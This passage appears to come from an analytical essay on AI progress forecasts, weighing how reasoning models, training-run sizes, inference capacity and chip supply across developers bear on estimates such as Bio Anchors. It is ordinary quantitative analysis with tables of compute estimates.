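Alexander links the bend in time horizons to test-time (inference) compute, but thinks it contributed little to the error in Bio Anchors. The twelve-order calculation gives a way to test this. At the measured rates, effective compute grows 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, so a 40% speedup adds about 0.41 a year. If the speedup has lasted from October 2024 until now, it has added about 0.9 orders of magnitude, or 7% of the distance from the AI of 2020 to human-level AI.

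Epoch AI's cost figures give a similar result. In its illustration, a developer using the new techniques could spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training to match a model that cost $200 million and $2 million for the same stages. The total falls 9.2-fold, or just under one order of magnitude. Both results support Alexander's view of the past, because a gain of that size is worth less than a year of progress at the measured rates.

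The speedup matters more for forecasts made today. An extra 0.41 orders of magnitude a year is slightly more than the 0.36 by which Cotra underestimated software progress, but her error had a larger effect because it began in 2020. The twelve-order calculation gives a date of about 2030 instead of 2032 if the 40% speedup continues, and 2028 if the 90% speedup does.

Reasoning models may not be responsible for all of this speedup. Epoch's index began accelerating five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model. The best score had risen by only about one point in the 13 months before the acceleration, so part of the speedup could be a recovery from a slow year. But Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Some of that gap may exist because developers now put most of their effort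 into reasoning models.

### Better models from smaller training runs

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-4.5 scored 137, a gap equal to nearly a year of progress at the recent rate. Yet Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the hundredfold growth between earlier GPT generations.

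GPT-4.5, which used ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, did at least as well as that increase predicts, so it was not evidence that pre-training had stopped working. The prediction comes from *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, in which tmychow used eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months to estimate how test scores rise with pre-training compute when software barely changes. GPT-4.5's problem was that developers had found ways to improve a model with less compute. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

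Large models are also expensive to run. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists the price of GPT-4.5's output as $150 per million tokens, compared with $15 for GPT-4o. Long reasoning multiplies the number of tokens, and the same amount of reasoning would have cost ten times as much on GPT-4.5, the larger model.

OpenAI could in principle have applied its new post-training to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI gives several reasons why it probably didn't. Reinforcement learning requires running the model over and over, which is slower and more expensive with a large model. OpenAI would also have needed more experiments and more high-quality training problems, and it was under pressure from competitors.

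GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the largest runs were growing 5× a year, enough for a 56-fold increase over that period. The largest runs often didn't produce the best models. Grok 4, which Epoch AI says had the largest known training run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, scored about the same on Epoch's index as o3-pro, which OpenAI had released a month earlier.

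This breaks the link between the size of the biggest training run and the capability of the best available AI, which compute-based forecasts such as Bio Anchors and Aschenbrenner's count rely on. During this period, a forecaster would have done better to look at how companies divided their compute.

Epoch AI expected the link to return, and in September 2025 it predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. It cites an estimate that developers could scale up the compute for reasoning methods tenfold every four months. If post-training starts at 1% of pre-training compute and grows at that rate, it would match pre-training in eight months. After that, increasing post-training further would take nearly as much compute as enlarging the whole training run.

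OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 169 on the index, but that score doesn't settle whether the prediction is right. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) acknowledges limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025, so the most recent part of the 5× trend is much less certain than the earlier part.

### Inference capacity and chip capacity

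If long answers are now a major source of capability, the supply of inference matters as much as the size of training runs. In November 2026, Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The second figure measures how fast all the chips together could do arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in inference. The part that extra arithmetic doesn't explain is

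4.6 / 2.6 ≈ 1.8

Li combined chip sales with an index that rates each type of chip on its memory and its communication with other chips, as well as on FLOP per second. The 1.8× therefore seems to come mostly from newer chips being better suited to running agents, which a count of FLOP doesn't measure, rather than from software progress.

Memory speed can limit a chip's output more than arithmetic does. To write one token with a model of 37 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, a chip has to read all 37 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second, which limits a single user to about 90 tokens a second, although the chip can do enough 8-bit arithmetic for about 27,000. Operators close this gap by serving hundreds of users at once, so that each reading of the parameters produces a token for every user. But the chip also has to store every user's conversation, and agents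 have very long ones. SemiAnalysis, which tests chips on such work, notes that these conversations strain the fast memory and force operators to move data to slower kinds. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models inference cost with separate limits for arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency.

Counting FLOP therefore misses real improvements in chips, much as clock speed did after 2004.

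### Total AI compute and who uses it

The supply of AI chips is still growing very quickly, but more slowly than in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, three times the total a year earlier. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, the total will grow 2.7× to about 53 million, as its growth rate slows toward that of sales.

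The leading AI companies use less than half of this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
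| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million chips were running at that point, allowing for the time data centers take to install them, so the five developers had about 38% of the total. OpenAI alone had about 11%.

OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in two years, or about 4× a year, which is faster than the world total. It can keep this up only while it can take a larger share from other users. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute, grow 33% faster than the total each year, and would have about 80% within five years. After that, growth of 4× a year would require the industry to more than double its capital spending annually, from a starting point of perhaps $1 trillion. The slowdown that OpenAI's spending projections imply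 after 2028 could therefore happen across the industry.

### Whether compute or efficiency drove the recent gains

These findings could mean that compute still drives progress but forecasters measure it at the wrong stage, or that more efficient use of existing models has become a separate source of progress.

Much of the evidence favors the first explanation. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while the best models' training runs barely grew. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. OpenAI also used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, and the price of renting chips has risen by about 30% this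 year.

Prices also suggest that reasoning models use more compute to do better work. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that the price of inference at a fixed quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price per token fell. The 0.73 estimate is uncertain, since leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data changes it by 0.49 log points a year.

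The second explanation is right about where the gains began. More chips alone would not have made it possible to match a model with a ninth of the compute. Researchers first had to find a way to make reinforcement learning work at scale, and a forecaster should count that discovery as software progress, equal to about two years of it at the ordinary rate of 3× a year. But the method improves models by giving developers a new way to use compute, so it doesn't reduce their need for chips.

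The weight a forecast gives to compute therefore depends heavily on which compute the forecaster counts. The table below fixes growth in effective compute at 10.7× a year and attributes to software the part that compute doesn't explain.

| What the forecaster counts | Growth a year | Weight of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of most of the best models after GPT-4 | Under 1.6× | Under 19% |
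| OpenAI's research and development compute, 2024–2025 | About 2.7× | 42% |
| All of OpenAI's compute | About 4× | 58% |
| The largest training runs | 5× | 68% |

The second row adjusts OpenAI's spending using Epoch AI's estimate that chips deliver 1.49× more performance per dollar each year. All four rows are rough, and the total of 10.7× predates most of the gains from reasoning models.

Total compute seems the most useful measure for a forecast, even though the count covers only one company and includes ordinary customer requests. It includes experiments, reinforcement learning and long answers, which the size of a training run does not. It also gives compute a weight close to the 54% from Alexander's figures. A forecaster who had followed only the final training runs of the best models would have concluded that compute hardly mattered after 2023, while OpenAI was quadrupling its supply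 every year.
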